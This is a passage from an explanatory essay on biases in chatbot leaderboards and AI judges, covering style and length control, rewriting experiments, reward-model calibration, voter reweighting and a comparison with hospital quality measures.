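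If style control removes a bias that hides ability, the adjusted ranking should agree better with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw, formatting-controlled and fully adjusted rankings with seven such benchmarks. They matched only identical versions of a model and required at least ten matches. The middle columns give the rank correlation with each benchmark.

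| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting controlled | Full adjustment | Change from formatting control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
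| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

Controlling for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks. The interval for each change includes zero, though only barely for FrontierMath, so none of the benchmarks shows that either ranking is better.

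The fall in all seven correlations isn't necessarily more conclusive than the separate intervals, because the benchmarks test many of the same models on related skills. A few models that the adjustment happened to move the wrong way could lower several correlations at once. If the adjustment made no real difference, the chance of all seven moving in the same direction would therefore probably be higher than the 1 in 64 expected from independent benchmarks.

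The test rules out a large improvement for the models it covers. The upper limit of the interval is a gain of 0.054 for the Epoch index and 0.035 for GPQA Diamond. Anyone who thinks formatting hides the true order of ability would have expected a larger gain. The results for benchmarks with few models rule out much less. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation among fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero. Comparing two rankings of the same models is more precise than that, but a gain of 0.2 for ARC-AGI-2 would still be compatible with the data.

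The full adjustment did worse than the raw ranking on six of the seven benchmarks. Its correlation with the Epoch index was 0.081 lower, and the interval for the change ran from −0.199 to +0.005. This suggests that the additional features, such as vocabulary variety, carry some information about ability.

The Epoch comparison also leaves out the models that style control affected most. On the live leaderboard of 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th, and neither model had an exact match in the index. Both moves may well have improved the ranking. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* gives an earlier release of the Mistral model a score of 133, which is 157th of 248 models, so second place does look too high, although newer releases can be much better.

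Two Google models on the live leaderboard did have matches in the Epoch index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3, yet voters ranked Pro ten places below Flash. Style control increased the gap to fifteen places. This pair is no more conclusive than Mistral's case, but it shows how easily one can pick an example to support either side.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with LMArena's. Controlling for formatting slightly raised the correlation in all four versions they tried, by 0.008 to 0.072, but again every interval included zero. A better match with LMArena would be weaker evidence of accuracy, because its voters may share the French voters' tastes.

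The benchmarks are themselves an imperfect standard, because they mostly test science, mathematics and programming, while Compar:IA's visitors also ask about cooking, careers and the law. A model that excels at FrontierMath can still be poor at explaining a tenancy agreement. A larger test could show which ranking better predicts benchmark scores, but people would still have to decide how well those scores reflect what they want from a chatbot.

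### Two explanations and two rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues offer the two familiar explanations for the link between formatting and votes, and both could be true. Formatting may bias voters, in which case style control removes that bias. Stronger models may also organise their answers more clearly, in which case style control removes part of the quality of those answers.

The models that voters preferred used more formatting. A model's average formatting had a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating and 0.46 with its rating after style control. Either explanation would produce this correlation, and the ratings come from the same votes in question. Telling the explanations apart would take randomised trials like those LMSYS had promised.

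Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its rank depends on presentation, but not which rank is right. They also want arenas to say that adjusting for length and formatting may remove some of the credit for a complete answer. The audit doesn't fully support Compar:IA's statement that the control removes the influence of length and formatting.

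Publishing both rankings is easy, and England's health service does something similar when it publishes palliative care rates alongside its mortality ratios. But most readers will look at whichever ranking appears first, so an arena's operators still have to choose a default. They also have to choose which adjusted ranking to show, since some models' positions differ by dozens of places between formatting control and the full adjustment. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend specifying the adjustments in advance. Otherwise, operators could try several and publish the one whose winner looked most plausible.

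## Experiments that change the style of an answer and keep its content

The French audit left open whether voters like formatting itself or the better answers that tend to come with it. An experimenter can find out by changing only an answer's formatting and asking the judge again.

Suppose one judge likes bold type, another cares only about accuracy, and the more accurate answers on a site tend to contain more bold. Both judges might choose the answer with more bold in 60 battles out of 100, and a regression on their votes would give bold the same weight for each. If someone removes the bold from the winning answers and repeats the battles, the judge who likes bold will change many verdicts, while the judge who cares only about accuracy will change none.

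Such an experiment shows whether formatting affects votes, but not whether those votes are mistaken, because bold type may help people find the step they need. An AI judge is supposed to stand in for these readers, even though it doesn't need that help itself.

Without an experiment, a correction has to rest on an assumption about quality. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) corrected reward models, AI models that score answers in place of people, mostly during chatbot training. They treated each score as true quality plus a bonus for length, estimated the bonus from the average score of answers of similar length, and subtracted it. Across 33 reward models, this raised accuracy on a test of picking the better of two answers by an average of 3.11 points. But the method assumes that average true quality is the same at every length, which is the question in dispute.

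### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used experiments to measure what reward models respond to. The quantity they wanted was:

effect = average of R(answer with the feature) − R(same answer without it)

R is the reward model's score, and the feature might be length or a positive tone. Nobody has ready-made pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, so GPT-4o rewrote each answer, with instructions to change nothing else. It also made changes nobody had asked for, such as correcting typing errors. A comparison between an original and its rewrite therefore includes the effect of those changes.

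To solve this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the original feature. They then compared the two rewritten versions with each other and left out the original. GPT-4o had corrected the typing errors in both, so the corrections cancelled out.

They tested this on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in reviews that did and left the others unchanged. The table shows the reward model's scores for two of the reviews.

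| | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

A naive comparison of the two originals gives an apparent drop of 2.4 points for starting with a vowel. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives a drop of 2.0 points for one review and none for the other, an average of 1.0. Comparing the first rewrite with the second gives drops of 0 and 0.1, an average of 0.05, close to the presumed true effect of zero. In the full experiment, the error in the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

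In another test, they used a program that rates how positive a text is, and selected reviews so that a growing share of the long ones were positive. As that share grew, the naive method gave a larger estimate of length's effect on the rating. Double rewriting gave an estimate near zero, even when every long review was positive.

For real reward models, naive comparisons gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One reward model, built partly to reduce length bias, had improved less than the naive estimates implied and might have begun to penalise complexity.

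Double rewriting assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under study. The first assumption is harder to meet when that feature is length, because a rewriter has to add material to lengthen an answer and remove material to shorten it.

The method also doesn't cancel a change of meaning that comes with the feature itself. When GPT-4o had to make a list of vegetables sound negative, it changed "popular choices" to "unpopular choices". In another case, it turned a description of what a criminal justice degree offers into one of what it doesn't offer. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The estimator counts this as an effect of tone, although the reward model may have given a lower score because the statement was false.

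### More words and more information

Longer answers usually contain more information, so Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from content in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They assume that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with entropy, a statistic from information theory.

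The experiments used AlpacaEval's instructions, baseline and judge, GPT-4 Turbo. When each of GPT-4's answers was pasted three times, its win rate fell below 50%, so the judge did not reward length alone. Asking for illogical or toxic answers with about the same information mass also lowered the win rate. Asking for detail raised it to 66%, and asking for brevity lowered it to 16%. Even length that looked useful helped only up to a point. GPT-4's answers won 71% of the time when they averaged 708 words, but 67% when they averaged 913.

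Hu and colleagues controlled for length by replacing the baseline, whereas AlpacaEval corrects for it by regression. They had GPT-4 answer every instruction at five lengths, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each tested answer with the baseline answer in the same length range. They also asked 25 people who work with language models to judge the answers.

| Win rate (%) | AI judge, usual baseline | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled | AI judge, matched baseline | People, matched baseline |
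|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1 | 5.7 | 25.7 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8 | 46.1 | 38.6 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

Asking GPT-4 for detailed instead of concise answers raised its win rate by 51 points with human judges and 50 points with the AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo. This counts against the idea that GPT-4 Turbo overvalued length compared with people, although the human judges were 25 specialists, who may not judge as ordinary users would.

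The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate the result at equal length, so Hu and colleagues are unfair to criticise it for differing so much from people's verdicts against the usual baseline. For the detailed answers in the table, it is within 4 points of people's verdicts on answers matched for length. For the concise answers, it is higher than those verdicts by 6 points for GPT-4 and 18 for Llama, so AlpacaEval's regression may well give short answers too much credit.

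The matching is rough, since answers of 40 and 190 words fall in the same band. GPT-4's concise answers won less than 30% of the time against GPT-4's own answers in the same band, so the two sets probably still differed in length or in how much they covered.

The matched baseline can also show how much of an improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues applied it to three sizes of the model Tülu 2, before and after training on human preferences. Training made the answers about 40% longer and raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points. With matched lengths, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained.

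### Questions that call for length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a correction for length should depend on the question, because explaining something to a five-year-old may take several paragraphs, while explaining what makes garlic taste hot may take two sentences. They built a reward model with separate scores for quality and length, and a third component that weights the length score according to the question. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with two existing methods that suppress length for every question.

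| | Accuracy | Errors where length didn't matter | Errors where length mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced training data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Separate length score, discarded | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both methods of suppressing length made the reward model less accurate overall. It chose the wrong answer less often on questions where length didn't matter, but more than twice as often on questions where it did. Weighting length by question avoided this loss of accuracy, but improved on the ordinary model by only one point.

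The data don't support everything the table's labels imply. Bu and colleagues sorted the examples by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer, not by reading the questions. A reward model that ignores length will almost inevitably do worse on examples where the longer answer won. The result shows that length helps predict people's preferences, more for some questions than others, but it can't show that people were right to prefer the longer answers.

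The variation is still a problem for a leaderboard with one weight for length. The link between length and people's ratings differed among questions from several internet forums, such as those for cooking, academia and legal advice. The adaptive model followed these differences better than the method that discards the length score.

### Markdown and padding

An answer's formatting is easier to change than its length without altering the content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (with features such as headings, lists and bold) and the other in plain prose. Five AI judges compared them in both orders. In another 50 pairs, an AI model had made one answer nearly three times as long by elaborating without adding facts. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the altered answer minus the share against it, so a judge with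 no preference would score zero.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Padded over original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown. Their preferences varied more on padding, though the negative scores for Claude and GPT-4o amount to only six and two pairs, respectively, and could be chance. All five favoured length when it was useful, choosing the full answer at least 88% of the time over a version Soumik had cut to about 40% of its length.

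To check whether markdown makes an answer better, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With 60 human verdicts, the true human figure could be from about 45% to 70%. The judges at the top of the range almost certainly choose markdown more often than people do, but the one at 73% may not.

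When two answers say the same thing, even a slight preference for markdown can decide every verdict, so these large scores don't mean that formatting outweighs substance. The same preference might hardly matter in a battle where one answer is clearly better. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

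Such preferences can also spread through training. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emoji among human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models. In its experiments, a reward model became significantly biased even when less than 1% of its training data was biased.

### The judges of 2026

Most of these judges are now old. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it tested, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also dates from early 2025. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026.

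Each test starts with two answers to a question, one known to be better. The researchers alter one answer and count how often the judge's verdict changes. They subtract how often it changes when they send the same prompt again, since an inconsistent judge would otherwise look biased. They call a judge biased if the difference is clearly more than 5 verdicts in 100.

For some alterations, including citations, padding and emotional tone, they tested the change on the better answer as well as the worse one. Among typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, the typical model chose the better answer 66% of the time before any alteration. Accuracy rose to 81% when the worse answer contained an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better answer contained it. These models were less likely to choose an answer with the invented citation whether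 it was the better or the worse one, so a test that added it only to worse answers would have made this bias look like good judgment.

The table shows how well the ordinary AI judges did on questions with definite answers, before and after the researchers padded an answer or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 group) | 86% | 81% |
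| GPT-4o (2024 group) | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 81% |

The newer judges lost at least as much accuracy as GPT-4o did, but their biases differed from those of the older judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts beyond chance, and at most 6% of the newer judges' verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five newer judges marked them down so heavily that padding the better answer could make it lose. The newer judges were no less sensitive to tone than the older ones.

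A correction therefore can't be carried over from an old judge to a new one. A fixed penalty for length, estimated when judges scored padded answers higher, would lower a padded answer's score twice if the new judge already scores padding lower. AlpacaEval's regression would at least re-estimate the effect of length from the new judge's verdicts.

The results for tone may overstate the bias. The two original answers were equally correct and differed only in clarity and coherence, and the emotional rewrites, written by an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, may have made some answers less clear. An angry explanation of a geometry problem, for example, may be harder to follow. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. The prompt accounted for 90% of the variation among the ordinary AI judges. They conclude that either the pairs where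 most verdicts changed are hard for any AI judge or the rewrites changed more than the tone, and that only human verdicts on the same pairs could show which.

### Training on rewritten answers

Researchers can also use rewritten answers to remove a bias. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one. They used GPT-4o-mini to change the length of the answers while keeping their content. They attributed a small reward model's preference for the longer answer to its length if the preference reversed in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions. This happened in 47% of the pairs.

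They trained the reward model on the reversed verdicts. They also trained it to prefer an original answer to a version of the same length with worse content, so that it would learn to judge content without relying on length.

To test the result, they used votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model matched the voters' choice only 25% of the time, and the retrained one matched it 49% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. The training seems to have removed the preference for length without teaching this small model what made the shorter answers better.

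The effect on a chatbot is more encouraging. A chatbot trained with the original reward model won 28.5% of comparisons with the model Llama 2, before any length correction. With the retrained reward model it won 32.6%, even though its answers were little more than half as long.

The 47% figure depends on the rewrites keeping the content the same. If shortening an answer removed a useful warning, the change in the reward model's verdict was correct, and the pair doesn't show a length bias. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to discard rewrites that had changed the content, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them. Either GPT-4o-mini rarely changed the content or the classifier missed many of the changes.

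Changing the question instead of the answer can avoid this problem, because the content stays the same. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues add a length requirement to the user's request and train the reward model to score the same answer differently depending on the request. But this teaches the reward model to judge length against an explicit instruction, and most users don't give one.

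### Human voters

There is much less evidence on people than on AI judges. Soumik's check used two people, and the 25 people in Hu and colleagues' study compared answers that differed in content as well as length. None of these experiments randomised the style of answers shown to voters on a public leaderboard, though LMSYS had said it looked forward to doing so. Because AI judges differ so much from one another, and sometimes from people, their results can't replace such a trial.

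A trial would need few votes. An arena could make a plain and a formatted version of one model's answer, with the same wording, and show them side by side to voters who don't know they are in a test. If the formatted version truly won 54% of votes, roughly the effect of extra bold in the French audit, about 1,200 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Arena has collected more than nine million votes. Separate estimates for code, recipes and legal questions would need about 1,200 votes each, and the effect may be smaller when the two answers also differ in content.

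A program could remove headings and bold type without changing a word, so this trial would avoid the main weakness of the rewriting experiments. Length would still be hard to separate from content, because halving an answer means deciding what to leave out. If voters preferred the formatted version, researchers would still have to find out whether it helped them, for example by checking whether people who read it repaired the tap more often than people who read the plain one.

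## Rankings corrected for who votes and what they ask

A model produces the length, formatting and tone of its answers, so adjusting for them risks over-adjustment. Variables fixed before the model answers, such as the prompt, its language, the voter and any earlier conversation, are the closest counterparts to a patient's illness on arrival, and adjusting for them doesn't remove anything the model did.

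### What random pairing balances

In a battle, both models get the same prompt from the same voter, so neither has an easier case. Arena also picks each pair of models without regard to who is voting, as *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes. Over many battles in the same month, every model should therefore get about the same mix of voters and questions, an advantage hospitals rarely have.

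The balance can fail between models that were on the site at different times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose models X and Y are equally good, and each beats a third model in 60% of English battles and 40% of non-English ones. If X fought all its battles in April 2023 and Y in January 2025, X would win 55% of the time and Y 51%. The Bradley-Terry model would then put X about 27 points ahead, which is most of the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

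*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation of a similar problem, with four models and two kinds of task. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task but only 20% on the second. When the mix of tasks shifted and D was retired halfway through, the order of the other three models changed. Retiring a model can therefore distort a ranking, but the simulated win rates differ so much between tasks that the result doesn't show how large the distortion is on the real site.

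The prompt mix can also appear to change because the labelling has changed, just as a hospital's case mix can appear to change when its coding does. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the share of prompts labelled "instruction following" drops sharply in 2025, largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter AI model for labelling them.

Random pairing also doesn't make the voters representative of other people. They chose to visit the site, and about 26% of their prompts in mid-2025 were about coding. The comparison is fair for those visitors, but someone who wants help with cooking or a tenancy agreement may need a different model.

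### Repeated prompts and retired models

In July 2025 Arena tightened its limits on repeated prompts. It keeps only a limited number of votes on the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined about 136,000 votes from April to July 2025 and found many prompts to remove. These included 205 versions of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", a popular test of chatbots. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles.

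Every model gets the repeated prompts, so they don't give any model an easier case mix. But they give trivial skills too much influence on the rankings, and developers can prepare for them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. However, limiting repeats can discard real demand if many people need the same thing.

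Nine days later Arena improved the weighting that offsets differences in how often models meet, because new models have few votes and retired models can't collect more. If one pair of models has met 400 times and another 100 times, each battle between the second pair counts four times as much. This makes the confidence intervals wider, so more models share a rank.

However, the new weights can't change what people asked at the time, so X's battles would still be mostly in English and its 27-point lead over Y would remain. Direct standardisation would remove the lead by applying both models' win rates to one common mix of languages. In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena promised to mark retired models, so readers would at least know that a score may be out of date.

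### Votes from direct chats

Arena also has a direct mode, in which users chat with a model they choose. According to LMArena, this mode originally had no voting. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, which continue the conversation. It started counting the votes from these battles in May.

Arena found two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. It added a term to the regression for each. Written out, the regression looks roughly like this, though Arena may code the last term differently:

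log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + p × d + q × (m(A) − m(B))

A is the model on the left, and d is 1 if the battle came from a direct chat and 0 otherwise. Similarly, m is 1 for a model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns and 0 otherwise. The weights of the two biases are p and q.

The preference for the left seems to occur only in direct chats. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any preference for either side in up to 1.5 million ordinary votes. Perhaps people who hadn't asked for a comparison click on the first answer to get on with their work. If each model's side is chosen at random, this habit favours none of them in the long run, and correcting for it mainly makes the scores more precise.

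The company advantage is more serious because it doesn't even out, and would raise the ranking of companies that are already popular. Suppose it is worth 30 points, and one company's models write 40% of the direct chats while another's write 2%. The first company's models would gain about 12 points on average in these battles, and the second's less than one.

LMArena had seen signs of this a year earlier, when it let users continue a conversation after voting. Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds, but the drop was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous winning answer. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed. Using a single weight for every company may therefore repeat the constant risk fallacy, because the weight could be too large for some companies and too small for others.

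These terms are still much easier to justify than a term for length. The side of the screen and the earlier turns are fixed before either model responds, and nobody chooses a model because it will appear on the left. The company term is slightly harder to justify. It may reflect the taste of users who had already chosen that company, or a model's skill at continuing text like its own. Someone who uses one company's models all day would benefit from that skill, but a general ranking shouldn't depend on which company's models started more of the conversations.

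The direct chats also changed the mix of prompts. According to Arena, their requests tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. Models retired before March 2026 never received these requests, and neither of the new terms corrects for this difference.

### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI collects all its votes for SEAL Showdown, a competing leaderboard, during ordinary chats. It occasionally asks a user to compare the next answer from the model they are using with one from another model. A model's judges are therefore often people who chose it, much as patients choose a hospital. Scale adds a term for whether a model was already part of the conversation, which can correct for an average advantage but not for every difference between one model's users and another's.

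Scale also controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. Slower answers won more often. The table shows how some models' ranks changed.

| Model | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
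| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

Scale suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that other causes are possible. One is that the extra time improved the answers, in which case controlling for loading time removes some of the benefit of thinking. In Scale's data, the versions of Claude that think before answering beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts.

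Loading time depends on the model and the computers that run it, unlike the earlier turns of a conversation. A score adjusted for loading time compares models as if they were equally fast, but people who use them experience different speeds.

### Recruiting voters to match a population

Scale reports that 88.6% of its users have a college degree and only 7.4% are 55 or older, but it doesn't reweight their votes. For its HUMAINE project, Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, sought balanced numbers from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the project, which recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models.

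Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to both models. They then chose an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities, such as reasoning and style. Health was the most common topic, and only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical help.

The researchers first estimated each model's general strength and how far each group's opinion departed from it. They then used post-stratification, which reweights the groups to match their shares of a target population:

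population score = s + (1/√3) × (age effect + ethnicity effect + politics effect)

Here s is the general strength, and each effect is the average of a model's departures in the relevant groups, weighted by the groups' census shares. Neither country's census covers politics, so the shares for political groups must come from another source. The factor 1/√3 puts the sum of the three effects on the same scale as a single effect.

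Age made the most difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older people in both countries, and had a 95.6% probability of being first overall.

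Some of these shifts are noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise alone should have shifted the rankings about as much between ethnic groups as between age groups, so the larger effect of age is probably real. Its cause is less certain. Older people may like different answers, or they may have asked about different things.

Post-stratification, like risk adjustment in hospitals, can correct only for what someone recorded. People who take paid surveys may differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues also didn't balance their sample by education or income, and caution that the results may not hold outside the two countries.

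### A ranking for each prompt

Arena has less information about its voters, but it records the language of each prompt. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues used about 89,000 of its votes to rank 52 models separately by language and task in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). The top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between the overall ranking and the rankings for families of related languages. xAI's Grok 4 ranked last for Arabic, Hebrew and related languages.

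These results probably exaggerate the disagreement. Moondra and colleagues ranked any group with at least 50 votes, which can mean that each model appears in only about two battles. They also tested each ranking's predictions on the same votes they had used to calculate it. Their finding that 72% of votes cancel one another out is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a 60–40 split between two models cancels 80 of every 100 votes.

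Jung and colleagues sorted prompts by topic and found that the rankings for some topics differed greatly from the overall ranking. The correlation with the overall ranking was over 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

A separate ranking for each topic soon runs out of votes. Queries in SQL, a language for databases, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which would take around a million votes in total. They therefore trained a language model on Arena's votes to read a prompt and predict every model's Bradley-Terry strength on it:

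log-odds that A beats B on prompt z = s(A, z) − s(B, z)

This lets a ranking for SQL use information from similar prompts. To rank models for any set of prompts, such as one company's past requests, the method averages the predicted win rates over those prompts and fits one set of strengths to the result. This works like direct standardisation, with predictions filling the gaps where a model has no votes. With 100 to 250 prompts, the method's rankings for mathematics and for Chinese came close to those calculated from actual votes.

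They tested whether these differences were real by building a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. In January 2025 the best version scored 1,389 on Chatbot Arena, 25 points above the best single model it could choose. A router also beat every model in its pool on LiveBench, whose questions have definite answers, so the predictions can't only reflect what pleases voters. But the method ranks models by prompt, not by voter, so if two people would prefer different answers to the same question, it averages their preferences.

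### Choosing whose votes count

Suppose younger voters prefer model J to model K in 60% of battles, and older voters prefer K in 65%. The overall winner then depends on the proportions of younger and older voters the ranking represents.

| Population the ranking represents | Younger | Older | J's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the site | 80% | 20% | 55% | J, by 35 points |
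| All adults in a country | 45% | 55% | 46% | K, by 26 points |
| Clients of a pensions adviser | 10% | 90% | 38% | K, by 89 points |

J leads whenever younger people make up more than 60% of the total. All three rows use the same votes, and a million more wouldn't show which row is right. A census can show how many older people a country has, but it is a value judgement whether a ranking should count everyone equally, weight people by how much they use chatbots, or count only those who will use a particular product. Leaving the votes unweighted is also a value judgement, because it gives the most weight to the people who visit most often.

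The same choice arises with prompts. Jung and colleagues call the composition of a prompt set "inherently a value-laden process", and they built a tool that lets people choose topics and weight them. A school, for example, can leave out software and give history more weight. The tool suits readers who know what they need, but the people who run a public leaderboard still have to choose a default ranking for everyone else.

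A single ranking can also hide how divided the voters are. In an example from *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, 60% of voters rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. A second electorate has ten groups with different tastes, but each voter's favourite is a, b or c. The two electorates produce identical results for every pair of models, so they get the same Bradley-Terry ranking. Its top three models include the favourite of every voter in the second electorate, but are the three least favourite of 40% of voters in the first.

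One alternative to choosing weights is to protect whichever group does worst. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, propose choosing among models at random, with probabilities that maximize the lowest win rate in any group. In the example above, always choosing J guarantees only a 35% win rate, because older voters prefer K, and always choosing K guarantees 40%. Choosing J 40% of the time and K 60% guarantees at least 44% in both groups, whichever model is the opponent.

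When Khalaf and colleagues split Arena's votes by language, this method spread its choices over four models, while the version that pools all votes chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. But splitting the votes this way protects a group of a hundred people as much as one of a hundred million. Someone also has to define the groups, and a split by language does not protect people whose preferences differ by age.

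## Agent Arena and ambulance patients: random assignment in place of adjustment

Random assignment gives the models on Arena a similar mix of prompts and voters, and it also balances differences that nobody recorded. In an emergency, something close to chance can affect which hospital a patient goes to, although nobody assigns patients to hospitals at random.

### Which ambulance comes

*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) relies on the fact that several ambulance companies often serve the same American neighbourhood. Dispatchers may send them in rotation, or call a neighbouring company when the usual one is busy. Neither practice depends on how ill the patient is, but the companies favour different hospitals. In an earlier study of New York City patients who lived in the same postcode as a public hospital, fire department ambulances took 64% of their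 patients to that hospital, while private non-profit ambulances took 29% of theirs.

Suppose one ambulance company takes 70% of its patients to hospital R and 30% to hospital S, and another does the reverse. The death rate is 16% among the first company's patients and 18% among the second's. If the two companies' patients were equally ill, the 2-point difference must come from the 40% of patients whose hospital depended on the company. For those patients, going to S instead of R raised the risk of death by 2 / 0.4, or 5 percentage points. Economists call the ambulance company an instrument, meaning something that affects survival only through the choice of hospital.

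For each patient, Doyle and colleagues scored the ambulance company by the average published rating of the hospitals where it took its other patients. They then compared Medicare patients from the same postcode who rode with different companies. The 546,700 patients had conditions such as strokes and broken thigh bones. People come to hospital with these conditions about as often at weekends as on weekdays, a sign that treatment can't wait.

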